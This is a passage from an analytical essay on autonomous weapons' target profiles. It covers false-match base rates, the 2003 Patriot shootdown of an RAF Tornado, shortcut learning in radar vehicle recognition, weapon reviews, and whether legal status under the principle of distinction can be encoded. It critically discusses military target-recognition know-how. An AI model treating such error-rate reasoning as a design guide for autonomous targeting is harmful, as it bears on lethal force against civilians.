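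American and allied Patriot batteries defending against ballistic missiles in Iraq in 2003 faced extreme base rates, with far more friendly aircraft than enemy missiles in the sky. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, the batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, at least eight of them successfully. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. With about 60 batteries deployed, there were millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft. In two incidents Patriots fired at coalition aircraft, one classified as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile, and three crew members died.

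If the batteries made two million observations, two such errors would be a rate of one in a million. The case does not fit the simple model neatly, because crews were supervising a largely automatic system, the electronic identification of friendly aircraft worked badly, and the board could not always establish what had caused the failures. But the board gave broadly the same explanation, that with so many observations "even very-low-probability failures" could kill friendly crews. It also noted that the operating procedures suited heavy missile attacks, which the crews did not face.

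### When the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes that the values of p and q from testing hold in the field, that the weapon examines each object once, and that its errors are independent.

Field conditions can change q by far more than a factor of ten, and a tenfold increase is enough to raise the chance of a wrong strike from 5% to 39%. Measuring q in advance is hard, particularly for profiles learned from examples. *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue* (2026) gives some idea of the range from a civilian task, in which image-recognition models look for people under trees. In scenes with no people, one model produced about 21 false detections per image at a permissive setting, while others produced few or none.

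N is uncertain too. For three of the models, most false detections overlapped people's belongings, but for the worst model only about 6% did. Some false detections were of small objects on the forest floor. A commander who counts lorries to estimate N may therefore be counting the wrong look-alikes.

Loitering weapons may examine the same object many times. Kress, Baggesen and Gofer (2006), in *Probability Modeling of Autonomous Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicles (UCAVs)*, modelled drones that did not remember which objects they had rejected. The outcome then depends on the ratio of targets to non-targets, whatever their absolute numbers. Applied to one launcher and 1,000 lorries, with unlimited flying time and no breakdowns, their formula gives a 47% chance of hitting the launcher and a 53% chance of hitting a lorry. That is worse than a single pass, because the drone re-examines many lorries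 before it finds the launcher. Kress and colleagues concluded that memory made little difference, but between a quarter and three quarters of the objects in their scenarios were valuable targets, and memory matters more when targets are rare.

A second look at the same lorry adds a new risk of a false match only if the weapon's errors vary from look to look, and often they won't. A lorry that matches because of its shape will probably match again, whichever weapon of that type examines it. Jacques gives an example with three kinds of non-target, which a munition falsely reports as targets 5%, 10% and 20% of the time, with an average of 10% across the mix. Once one munition has falsely reported an object, that object is more likely to be of a kind easily mistaken for a target, so the chance that a second munition repeats the mistake rises to 14.5%.

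This is why Jacques rejects calculating the result for one munition and extrapolating to several. That method treats each munition as if it encountered a new arrangement of vehicles, but they all encounter the same one. In one of his simulations, two munitions destroyed the target 20% of the time when they flew the same path and 26% of the time when they flew in opposite directions.

Shared errors also weaken the safeguard of requiring a second munition to confirm each match. If errors were independent, confirmation would cut q from 0.001 to 0.000001 and p from 0.9 to 0.81. Under that assumption, Jacques found that confirmation raised mission success from 14% to 38% in a case where false matches were common, but slightly reduced it in another where they were rare and the warhead was highly lethal. Confirmation would help much less if both munitions used the same software and viewed a lorry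 from the same angle. Jacques recommends having the munitions approach from different directions, which reduces shared errors but does not remove them.

Machine-learning research outside the military suggests that shared errors are normal. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, found correlated errors throughout the cases they simulated, especially between models with similar algorithms, training data or underlying foundation models. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of one language model had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters because they tended to be right or wrong together. Mixing different models raised the figure only to about 2.2. These numbers do not carry over to weapons, since forecasting differs greatly from target recognition, but identical weapons are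 prone to fail together for the same reasons.

The average number of wrong strikes does not show whether errors are independent or share a cause. Suppose that 50 weapons able to strike repeatedly each examine 1,000 different lorries, and that q averages 0.001. The expected total is 50 wrong strikes per operation, and if errors are independent, nearly every operation would produce between about 35 and 65. Now suppose that the profile makes no false matches in nine operations out of ten, but that in the tenth a common cause, such as unusual weather or a new type of lorry body, raises q to 0.01 for every weapon. That operation would produce about 500 wrong strikes, though the average would still be 50. Trials in ordinary conditions would record no false matches.

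The harm would also fall repeatedly on the same people. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) raises this concern about banks and employers that use the same model, since if one wrongly rejects a person, the others are likely to do so too. Similarly, if a driver's lorry happens to fit the target profile, every weapon in the area that uses that profile could mistake it for a target.

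## Profiles learned from data, and what a commander can know about them

The 155 BONUS submunition rejects objects outside limits of height, width and heat that people set. When designers use machine learning, they don't set such limits. They collect examples of the intended targets and of other things, and a training procedure finds some way of telling them apart. The resulting learned profile may recognise a tank that is half hidden or seen from an odd angle, which is very hard to write rules for, but it gives the commander no list of conditions to read.

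### From labelled examples to a threshold

People first label radar images, photographs or sound recordings with what each one contains, such as a T-72 tank or a lorry. The model is a long formula that uses adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn an image or recording into a score for each label. Training software runs an example through the model and calculates a penalty, commonly −ln(s), where s is the score between 0 and 1 that the model gave the correct label. A score of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.1, and a score of 0.1 gives a penalty of about 2.3. The software then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats the process for thousands or millions of examples.

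In use, recognition often has two stages. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) describes these stages for synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which can image the ground by day or night and in any weather. Detection finds the parts of a large image that may contain an object, and classification assigns each object to a category. A weapon can make a false match at either stage, by detecting a vehicle where there is only a shed or by classifying a lorry as a missile launcher.

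The designers also choose a threshold, t. The model gives each object x a score f(x) for the label "target", and the profile matches every object whose score is at least t. Raising t lowers the chance of matching a look-alike, but also of matching a real target, much as raising the trigger weight of a mine does.

A score of 0.95 does not mean that 95% of objects with that score are tanks. Tanks may have been far more common in the training examples than they are on the road below. A model that has to assign one of ten labels will also give one of them to an object of an eleventh kind, sometimes with a high score.

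A person can check a lorry's dimensions against the limits in a written rule. A stored library of signatures, like the ship recordings in some torpedoes, is harder to read because a match depends on a measure of similarity. But a person can still list the entries, delete one, or check how close a ferry comes to the nearest entry. A learned profile can't be inspected in either way. Van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, adapted a model with 304 million parameters to recognise military vehicles (*Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, 2025). Nobody could go through those parameters and find the ones that represent a gun barrel.

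### Features that nobody chose

Training favours any feature that separates the examples, whether or not it belongs to the object. If every tank in the training images stands on grass and every lorry on tarmac, the model can do well by recognising grass. Researchers call this shortcut learning. (If the examples include people, skewed data can also make a model more likely to match some groups than others.)

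*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) measured the effect using MSTAR, a set of radar images of ten military vehicles that American defence agencies released in the late 1990s. Modern models identify the right vehicle about 99% of the time. Shaya blanked out the middle of every image, leaving only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide, and trained and tested a model on what remained. It still identified the missing vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. A model given only the vehicle and its immediate surroundings scored 98.5%, so the wider background was not necessary. But we can't tell from a score of 99% whether a model has used the vehicle or the background. Researchers had warned about this flaw in MSTAR since 2004.

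Shaya then turned to a newer and harder dataset from *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), which contains drone-borne radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle in five scenes. He trained models on the two open scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and tested them on the factory, city and woodland scenes. Random guessing would give 2.5% accuracy.

| What the model saw | Accuracy on unused images from the training scenes | Accuracy in new scenes |
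|---|---|---|
| The whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Only the vehicle and a margin around it | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Only the background | 75.6% | 6.9% |

The background raised the model's accuracy in the training scenes but lowered it in the new ones. This cannot fully explain the drop in the new scenes, because accuracy also collapsed when the images showed little besides the vehicle. Those images still included some of the surroundings, since the visible square was 80 pixels wide and a typical vehicle filled about 45. Nearby buildings and trees also change the radar return from the vehicle itself. A model that other researchers had pretrained on about 180,000 radar images did no better in the new scenes, with an accuracy of 16.8%.

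The viewing angle mattered nearly as much. Shaya trained models on images taken from one or more angles above the horizon and tested them at others. Models trained at a single angle were 83% to 89% accurate at that angle. Average accuracy fell to 57% at angles 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, and to 26% at 45 degrees. Spreading the same number of training images over more angles did not help.

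In another experiment, which bears more directly on false matches, Shaya trained a model on images of 30 vehicle types at the test angle and of the other ten types only at an angle 45 degrees away. The model recognised those ten types only 9.0% of the time, compared with 22.4% when none of its training images showed vehicles from the test angle. It assigned 89.5% of their images to one of the 30 better-covered types. It identified those 30 types correctly 69% of the time, so a user would have had little reason to suspect a problem. In a weapon, the gap in the training data could be a local make of lorry, which the model might report as a military vehicle that the data covers better.

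These percentages measure how well the models named one vehicle type out of 40, not how often a weapon would strike the wrong target. A weapon meant for tanks would do no harm by confusing two models of bus. Shaya also used ready-cropped images that each contained one vehicle, and trained most of his models with the same design and training method. The lesson for weapons is that a very good test score can be a poor guide to performance a few kilometres away. Even the harder dataset was collected in fairly favourable conditions. Its makers spaced the vehicles apart and collected most of the images at night in light wind without rain or snow.

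### Snow, distance and borrowed training data

Models that work on ordinary photographs have similar problems. Van Woerden and colleagues collected about 50 public photographs of each of 18 military vehicle types and used 16 of each type for training. They started with CLIP, a family of models that learn from pictures paired with text. Without extra training, one such model identified the vehicle correctly 55.6% of the time. After they retrained only its final layer on the training photographs, it reached 84.0%.

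They then covered part of each test image with small grey dots to imitate snow. With 30% of the image covered, the retrained model scored 43.1%, worse than the original model's 49.1%. Someone who had tested only on clear photographs would have chosen the model that did worse in simulated snow. A model with every layer retrained did better, scoring 93.3% on clear images and never falling below the original as the dots increased. Grey dots are a crude stand-in for snow, which also settles on a vehicle and hides its outline. The team also ran each evaluation only once.

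Armed forces have few military images to train on compared with the vast civilian collections, so they have reason to use models that were trained on public data. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), from TNO, other research institutes and several European defence companies, tested eight families of publicly available detection models. They used 3,316 frames of private military footage from France and Norway, which could not have been in any public model's training data.

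They scored the models by average precision, which combines the share of real objects a detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct, across all confidence thresholds. The best model scored 29.3% out of a possible 100%. On a stricter version of the measure, no model reached 10% for small objects seen from the air, as an attack drone would see them. The stricter version is somewhat harsh, because a model lost marks if the box it drew around a tank left out the gun barrel.

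Liezenga and colleagues also gave each model extra training on civilian drone footage of Chinese towns. This raised the best model's average precision on aerial views from 18.7% to 25.8%, but lowered it on ground views from 29.7% to 21.9%. They concluded that training on military images is still crucial. Their study can't show how much such training would help, because it didn't include a model trained on military images. They also merged tanks, cars and vans into one "vehicle" class, so even a model with a perfect score would not have distinguished a tank from a van.

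### When both sides drive the same tank

More military footage would fix some of these failures, and the war in Ukraine produces a great deal of it. But footage of vehicles' shapes can't teach a model to tell the two sides apart when both use the same vehicles. Both armies in Ukraine use Soviet-designed vehicles such as the T-72, and each has captured vehicles from the other, so even a model that recognises T-72s perfectly will match both sides' tanks. If a weapon using that model is equally likely to meet any of 30 enemy and ten friendly T-72s, one strike in four will hit its own side.

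The radar image of a tank doesn't show who is driving it, and better recognition of vehicle types does not change that. In *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025), models trained on simulated radar images misread about a fifth of T-72 images as an older tank, the T-62. When the researchers counted both as main battle tanks, accuracy on the combined class was 92%. Confusing the two types matters little to a commander who wants to hit enemy tanks.

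Developers could try labelling the training examples by owner. *Self-Supervised Real-Time Tracking of Military Vehicles in Low-FPS UAV Footage* (2025) describes a benchmark of 18,421 drone video frames from Telegram, X and YouTube that resemble real combat. It sorts vehicles into heavy armour, lighter military vehicles and trucks, but doesn't label which side owns them. If it did, a model might learn to recognise the camera or the countryside instead of the vehicle's owner, for example because much of the footage of Russian vehicles comes from Ukrainian drones. Painted markings are more directly tied to ownership, but mud can cover them and an enemy can copy them.

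Soldiers usually judge which side a tank belongs to from its location, where it came from and what their own units report. A commander can use the same knowledge by releasing the weapon only over ground that the enemy firmly holds. The limit on area then separates enemy tanks from friendly ones, so the profile only has to find tanks. This works badly where the front line is moving or the two armies are mixed together.

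Reports about weapons in Ukraine often fail to distinguish two functions. In the first, a pilot picks out a vehicle on a screen and software keeps the drone on course if jamming cuts the radio link. Kateryna Bondar, in a March 2025 report for the Washington think tank CSIS, estimated that automating the last stage of flight raises the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20% to around 70–80%. But the ICRC would not class a weapon as autonomous where a person has already chosen the vehicle, and Bondar's figures do not measure false matches.

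With the other function, the drone searches for a target itself, and the public evidence for this is weaker. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service published details of a Russian attack drone, the V2U, and said it could search for and select targets autonomously. The listed components included a commercial Nvidia processor, which is good evidence that the drone could run a recognition model in flight. It does not establish which objects the model matched, or how often the drone struck something that no operator had selected, and the statement came from a party to the war. Makers' claims need the same caution. Rafael advertises automatic target recognition for its SPICE-250 glide bomb, but a demonstration on targets chosen by the maker can't reveal the false match rate. To measure that rate, an outsider would need records of everything the weapon had examined, including what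 it passed over.

### What it means to understand a profile

A commander could understand a profile in the sense of knowing its parameters, knowing what besides the intended targets would match it, or knowing its tested error rates. For a landmine, the first two are nearly the same, because anyone who knows that a 10 kg load sets it off can work out that a child will too. If a learned profile has 304 million parameters, a commander could know every one of them and still have no idea whether an ambulance would match it.

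In his 2019 paper for Article 36, Moyes asks that commanders understand what will trigger the weapon in practice, including things they do not mean to attack. He does not ask them to know sensor values, but he says this understanding depends on testing. If a weapon identifies targets by engine heat, he argues, it would be wrong to test it only on armoured vehicles and then tell the commander that it targets nothing else.

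Article 36's policy note of November 2019, also by Moyes, distinguishes two kinds of ignorance. Users may know what a weapon is meant to hit but not which physical features it responds to, or they may not know what else it might hit. The second is much more dangerous. If testers had tried a weapon on every kind of object present in an area, a commander could know what else it would strike there without knowing why.

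The ICRC places the legal judgement before activation, so a commander can make it only by foreseeing what could set the weapon off. With an opaque profile, nobody knows which features it rests on, so nobody can work out what else has those features. Common sense is little help because, as Moyes notes, the things that a learned profile wrongly matches may not look anything like the target to a person. The ICRC concludes that using a weapon whose output the user cannot understand, predict or explain is "tantamount to blind firing". It regards such a weapon as indiscriminate by nature, which would make it unlawful already, and both organisations want this written into a new treaty.

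Defenders of learned profiles can reply that commanders rely on tested reliability for every weapon. An artillery officer uses firing tables that other people compiled from trials, and need not understand the chemistry of the propellant. A sentry cannot fully explain how they recognise a tank, either. A commander would have more useful information about a learned profile that matched one civilian lorry in 10,000 in good tests than about a readable rule that nobody had tested.

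This reply is right that nobody needs to know the parameters. In the ICRC's own comparison, someone who uses a laser-guided bomb has to know that the guidance depends on a laser, because smoke can interfere with it. That user can know when the weapon fails without studying optics. The ICRC also asks only for a "reasonable degree of certainty" about a weapon's effects.

But the comparison with artillery fails when conditions change. A gun crew can use physics to adjust the results of a shell's trials for a headwind or a cold day. No one has a similar correction for moving a recognition model from sandstone to a factory yard, where accuracy in Shaya's experiment fell by 74 percentage points. It is hard even to say which changes matter without knowing which features the model uses. A new colour of tarpaulin might affect accuracy a great deal even if new snow has no effect.

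Tests would therefore have to cover a great many conditions, with many trials for each. If a weapon has a chance q of matching a look-alike, the chance that it matches none of n different look-alikes is (1 − q)ⁿ. This falls below 5% once n reaches about 3/q, so testers who want to be reasonably confident that q is no higher than 0.0001 need about 30,000 look-alikes without a single match. In the earlier example of one launcher among 1,000 lorries, a q that low still left a 5% chance of hitting a lorry.

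The 30,000 trials also have to be independent. Shaya points out that images of the same vehicle from neighbouring angles are near-duplicates, so 3,000 pictures of each of ten lorries would amount to far fewer than 30,000 independent trials. If terrain, season and time of day all affect the result, testers need a similar number of trials for each combination the weapon may meet.

Tested error rates are a sound basis for judgement where the place resembles the tests and contains few kinds of object. Open sea and empty desert can meet that condition, but a town rarely will, because nobody can list everything in it. "Understanding" a learned profile should therefore mean knowing its error rates for the kinds of object in the area under the conditions expected that day, and knowing which conditions the testers left out. The ICRC's position is stricter about opacity itself, but it agrees with this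 standard on one common case. In the ICRC's view, activating a weapon without knowing whether anything other than enemy military vehicles could trigger it, and if so what, is an indiscriminate attack.

### The Tornado over Kuwait

Written criteria do not guarantee this kind of understanding either. Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq when an American Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. The battery's crew fired, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator. This was one of the two Patriot firings at coalition aircraft that the Defense Science Board examined.

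*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's account of the British inquiry, explains that the Patriot computer classified objects by comparing their flight path and other characteristics with programmed criteria. One criterion was the lack of a reply to an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge. The criteria were "very broad" because the programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world. A Tornado descending towards its base with a transponder that was not working met all of them. The inquiry board thought the criteria should have been "much tauter" and based on the known threat from Iraq.

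Unlike the parameters of a neural network, these criteria were open to inspection before the war. To prevent the accident, somebody would have had to read them, compare them with the paths of coalition aircraft landing in Kuwait, and allow for one of those aircraft failing to answer the challenge. With tighter criteria, however, the battery might have missed a type of missile that nobody knew Iraq had.

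The IFF check shows the weakness of relying on a signal from the thing that needs protection. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave the crew no warning. The battery's encrypted challenge worked, but the codes for the simpler one that all coalition aircraft used had not been loaded. The computer got no reply and counted that as evidence that the aircraft was hostile. According to the Defense Science Board, many training exercises had already revealed the encrypted system's poor performance, but nobody had fixed it.

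A person decided to fire, so this was not strictly an autonomous strike. The crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had focused on generic threats rather than false alarms. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. The Ministry of Defence reports that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

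The British inquiry named eight groups of contributory factors, including the rules of engagement and the routing of aircraft. American investigators put more weight on the transponder. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the transponder's failure and found that the crew had followed existing procedures. Both accounts can be true, because a working transponder would have saved the aircraft and a narrower profile probably would have too. Some transponders will always fail, but a commander can narrow a profile before a war starts.

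### Profiles that change after activation

The discussion so far has assumed that the profile stays fixed while the surroundings change. Designers can keep a learned profile fixed by freezing its parameters when training ends. They could also let the weapon keep adjusting the parameters during an operation, so that it adapts to a new landscape or a new kind of camouflage.

A weapon that develops or refines its profile after activation would undermine the commander's judgement in a more basic way than opacity does. Moyes argues in his paper for Article 36 that the commander's earlier judgement would then concern conditions that no longer apply. Good test results would not help, because the testers examined a different profile. Training also needs correct labels, and nobody is there to supply them during an operation. After one mistaken strike on a lorry, a weapon that treated its own matches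 as correct examples could learn to classify lorries as targets.

Some changes to a profile after launch do not raise this objection. Kish, Jacques and Pachter modelled search munitions that loosened their threshold on a schedule as the flight went on. Analysts could calculate the whole schedule and its error rates beforehand, so a commander could approve it just as they would a fixed threshold. The objection applies to changes that depend on what the weapon encounters and that no person approves.

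Moyes accepts changes between uses, provided that someone has approved the new profile and the commander understands it. Even these changes need care, because retraining can make a model worse in conditions that nobody is testing. When Liezenga and colleagues added drone footage to the training data, their best model improved on images taken from the air but got worse on images taken from the ground. Van Woerden and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a model, which made it better in clear weather but worse in simulated heavy snow. An army that updates its drones to recognise a new enemy vehicle should therefore repeat the old tests as well as run new ones.

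### What a weapon review can catch

The legal check on learned profiles is the weapon review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires member states that develop or acquire a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The ICRC argues that reviewers can do this only if the weapon is understandable and predictable enough for them to anticipate how it will behave. It also holds that a state must review a weapon again when a change, including one caused by machine learning, affects how the weapon selects or strikes targets.

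A state could exploit this by approving a weapon whose profile changes by itself, then arguing that later changes are part of the approved design and need no further review. Moyes calls that "highly erosive" of the purpose of reviews, since few things matter more to a weapon's legality than what it treats as a target.

A demanding reviewer could catch many of the failures described above. Shaya's test with the vehicle blanked out requires only an extra training run, and would show whether a model can score well from the background alone. A reviewer could also ask for error rates on civilian vehicles that were missing from the training data, or insist that the weapon hold fire when its viewing angle is far from any it was tested at. Shaya suggests passing such cases to an analyst, but an autonomous weapon has no analyst to consult after activation.

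Reviewers cannot know where a future commander will use the weapon, so they assess it for its normal or expected uses. A profile that passes this review may still be wrong for a particular war. The Patriot criteria, for example, were broad enough to cover the world's anti-radiation missiles. That might seem sensible to someone reviewing a weapon for worldwide use, but it became dangerous in airspace full of friendly aircraft. Somebody has to check the profile again for each operation, against what is likely to be in the area.

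Reviews are also limited because each state reviews its own weapons. In Article 36's paper, Moyes points out that reviewers only have to apply existing law, which has no explicit rule on, for example, weapons that develop their own profiles. Two states could therefore test the same learned profile, get the same error rates and reach opposite conclusions, much as Germany and Italy did over the MIFF mine.

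## Whether legal status can be encoded

Even a learned profile that matched every T-72 tank and nothing else could match unlawful targets, such as a tank in a museum or a burnt-out hull in a field. A sensor detects physical features like heat and shape, but an object's legal status also depends on what people are doing with it, what they plan to do with it, and what an attacker would gain by destroying it.

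### Nature, location, purpose and use

Under Additional Protocol I, an object can contribute to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use. Tanks and warships contribute by nature, because they are military equipment regardless of how they are being used. A hill that overlooks a supply road contributes by its location. A bridge that enemy troops are about to cross contributes by its purpose, meaning its intended future use, and a hotel where troops are sleeping contributes by its present use. An object is civilian unless it contributes to military action in one of these ways and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage at the time.

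Sensors are best at recognising objects that are military by nature. A tank needs armour and a gun, which give it a shape few civilian vehicles share. A weapon can also measure its own position and compare it with a map, but a map doesn't show whether a hill matters in the current battle. A commander who already knows that it does can aim an ordinary shell at its coordinates.

Purpose is the hardest ground to detect, because it consists of the enemy's intentions. A sensor could detect only signs of them, such as a column of vehicles heading for a bridge. The ICRC argues that such signs are too varied and dependent on context to standardise in a target profile. Use is sometimes visible, as when troops fire from a farmhouse window, but often a roof or a tarpaulin hides it.

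| Object | Ground | What a sensor might detect | What its status also depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | Nature | Heat, outline, radar return | Whose it is |
| Air-defence radar that is transmitting | Nature | Its radio signal | Whose it is |
| Civilian lorry carrying shells | Use | Heat, outline, perhaps weight | Its cargo |
| Bridge | Location, purpose or use | Outline, position | Both sides' plans |
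| Disabled tank | Nature | Outline, perhaps heat | Whether anyone could repair it or fire its gun |
| Captured ambulance | Use, if any | Outline, emblem | What its captors are carrying in it |

The radar is the easiest case. It has to transmit to find aircraft, so its signal shows that it is working at that moment. The sensor therefore detects almost exactly what makes the radar useful to the enemy. Mistakes are still possible, since civilian radars transmit too and both sides may own the same model.

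A disabled tank is harder to classify. If it has only lost a track, its gun may still work and a repair crew may have it moving by morning, so destroying it can offer a definite advantage. Destroying a burnt-out hull offers none, so the hull is no longer a military objective. Both have the outline of a tank. A profile that also requires heat will exclude a cold wreck, but it will also exclude an intact tank with its engine off, and it may match a wreck still hot from burning ten minutes ago. Striking a wreck often only wastes a munition, but it can also kill medics, scrap collectors or a wounded crew, whom the law protects.

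The lorry's legal status depends on its cargo. A lorry loaded with shells sits low on its axles, but so does one loaded with cement. Its status can also change within the hour, once the driver has delivered the shells. The ICRC gives the similar example of a civilian vehicle that an army requisitions to take soldiers to the front, which contributes to military action only while the army uses it that way.

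A sensor can recognise a bridge fairly easily, but measurements of the bridge cannot show the advantage of destroying it, because that depends partly on the attacker's own plans. For example, destroying the bridge on Wednesday would be a mistake if the attacker's tanks need to cross it on Thursday.

A captured ambulance keeps its protection if its captors go on carrying wounded people in it. If they use it to take ammunition to the front, it can become a military objective, although the Geneva Conventions normally require a warning first. Its shape and red cross are the same in both cases.

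### The argument from context

These cases support a general argument against relying on a target profile to apply the law:

1. An object's legal status depends partly on its context, including its use, both sides' plans and the time.
2. A target profile contains only features that sensors can detect, apart from conditions on the weapon itself, such as timers.
3. Two objects can have the same detectable features and a different legal status.
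4. A match with the profile therefore cannot, by itself, establish that an object is a lawful target.

The argument depends mainly on its third step, which people often leave out. If a lorry full of shells and a lorry full of flour produce the same readings, any mechanism that receives only those readings, from a spring to a neural network, must treat the two lorries alike and will be wrong about one of them.

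Better sensors would weaken the third step in some cases. A sensor that could detect explosives through a tarpaulin would distinguish the two lorries. But no sensor pointed at a bridge could detect that the attacker needs it on Thursday. Somebody would have to give the weapon that information, and then a person's judgement, rather than the match, would determine the bridge's status.

The words "by itself" also matter. A soldier looking at a lorry through binoculars has only what they can see to go on, and the law requires feasible verification, not certainty. But the soldier can wait, follow the lorry, or radio someone who saw it being loaded.

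In *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*, Suchman (2016) makes a deeper version of the argument. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology who worked for twenty years at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, wrote the paper for a CCW meeting. She points out that an order or a law never lists every condition in which it applies, because nobody can foresee them all. Soldiers fill the gaps with what armed forces call situational awareness, an understanding of their surroundings that includes politics and culture as well as military facts. Suchman thinks it is useful for rules to be open in this way, because people can then apply them in situations the drafters never imagined.

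Suchman argues that a machine's designers have to specify, in advance and without ambiguity, the conditions under which it should act. The law gives them little help. Additional Protocol I in effect defines a civilian as anyone who is not a combatant, and Suchman notes that the 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense. She concludes that nobody can translate the principle of distinction into code, and that autonomous weapons aimed at people, or at vehicles and buildings with people inside, are unlawful.

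Suchman supports this with a distinction the computer scientist David Parnas drew in the 1980s when criticising the Strategic Defense Initiative, an American plan for a missile shield. Simulated tests can show that software meets its specification, but they can't guarantee that the specification suits the conditions in which the software will be used. The Patriot computer that misclassified the British Tornado in 2003 seems to have worked as specified, but the specification did not suit the airspace over Kuwait.

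Part of Suchman's argument is out of date. In 2016 she found no evidence of progress in giving machines situational awareness, and she did not expect machine learning to help, because it depends on data in specified formats. General-purpose AI models now follow loosely worded instructions and describe unfamiliar scenes without anyone spelling out the conditions, so we can no longer assume that designers can encode only explicit rules. But a better model on board a drone would still have only the information from its sensors and radio links, and it could not determine from a closed tarpaulin that a lorry contained flour. Her argument is now stronger if it rests on this lack of information rather than on a lack of intelligence.

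In *The Compatibility of Autonomous Weapons with the Principle of Distinction* (2020), Elliot Winter, a lecturer in law at Newcastle University, accepted that machines might already be better than people at observing and recognising things. But distinction also requires judgement based on situational awareness, where machines were much more limited, so Winter concluded that using autonomous weapons with the technology of the time would be unlawful. That conclusion could stop applying as the technology improves, whereas Suchman thinks the problem is probably unsolvable.

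Both concern whether the machine has the abilities that the law presupposes. *The Concept of "The Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2023) challenges all criticisms of this kind, including the claim that machines can never comply with the law because they lack human understanding. A simpler objection is that the law addresses people, so the legal question is whether the commander has good enough grounds for expecting the weapon to strike only lawful targets. In the right place, a commander might have such grounds even if the machine has no judgement.

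### Choosing the setting

The main reply from defenders of autonomous weapons is that a commander can judge legal status, leaving the weapon to recognise a kind of object. Wood (2025), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, argues that the principle of distinction mainly regulates how people use weapons, not the weapons themselves. In a war between regular armies, telling lawful targets from unlawful ones often means recognising a tank, a fighter jet or a bunker. A commander can decide that enemy tanks are lawful targets and activate the weapon in a valley that contains enemy tanks and nothing similar, so that the weapon only has to find tanks.

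This reply accepts the conclusion of the argument from context, that a match alone does not establish an object's status. But a match in a well-chosen place may be very good evidence of that status. If there are no flour lorries in the valley, it doesn't matter that the profile would match one. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* similarly argues that critics wrongly treat reliability as a simple measure. Even an opponent, Sparrow (2016), grants in *Robots and respect* that the ethical case for autonomous targeting in restricted domains is stronger than critics have acknowledged, though he still finds something wrong with such targeting.

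Suchman concedes part of it too. She writes that autonomous systems can be reliable to the extent that people can specify, engineer and stabilise their surroundings, as they do for a robot on an assembly line. She also excludes from her argument defensive weapons that respond to an unambiguous signal from an incoming uncrewed device. But she denies that combat is ever as stable as a factory, partly because opponents work hard to defeat any assumption about how they will behave. She and Wood therefore disagree about the conditions of combat as much as about what machines can do.

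Some of Wood's examples make recognition sound easier than it is. Wood writes that military aircraft fly far faster than airliners and carry IFF equipment, and that the targets of anti-missile systems can only be hostile. But military helicopters and transport aircraft are no faster than airliners. IFF identifies only friendly aircraft that reply, so a missing reply may just mean a broken transponder, as it did with the Tornado. The same accident showed that a profile meant for missiles can also match a friendly aircraft.

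The reply works only if the commander knows what else is in the valley and nothing else with the same features arrives while the weapon is active. If a convoy of refugees drives in at noon, a judgement that was sound at dawn no longer holds. The ICRC therefore wants users to limit these weapons to targets whose legal classification will probably stay the same between activation and strike.

Wood and the ICRC disagree most sharply about false matches that the commander expects. Wood thinks that using an anti-tank weapon where civilian construction vehicles are also at work, some of which it may strike, could still be lawful if destroying the tanks is important enough, no available weapon is more discriminate, and the expected harm to civilians is not excessive. According to the ICRC, activating a weapon where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger strikes is an indiscriminate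 attack, which no military advantage could justify.

Wood defends the more permissive view with a thought experiment. An enemy headquarters in a city contains soldiers and five to ten civilians, and is valuable enough militarily that up to twenty civilian deaths would be proportionate. A guided bomb would kill everyone inside. A small armed drone that recognises combat dress and rifles would kill the soldiers and three to five of the civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a broom for a rifle. Since the drone would kill fewer civilians, Wood argues, the attacker is not permitted to use the bomb. One could object that the bomb kills civilians incidentally, whereas the drone fires at civilians as such. Wood answers that the drone is not an agent and only executes a process. The person who chooses the weapon directs it at the headquarters in either case.

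This argument is persuasive for the headquarters, because a person has already picked out a lawful target and the alternative is a bomb that would kill more people. It is harder to apply to a weapon that searches a valley. If that weapon destroys a digger five kilometres from the nearest tank, its loss is not a side effect of hitting anything else. Wood could reply that the target is all the tanks in the valley together, but it is disputed whether the law allows that. For weapons that search, the ICRC's stricter view is more convincing.

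### Keeping to objects that are military by nature

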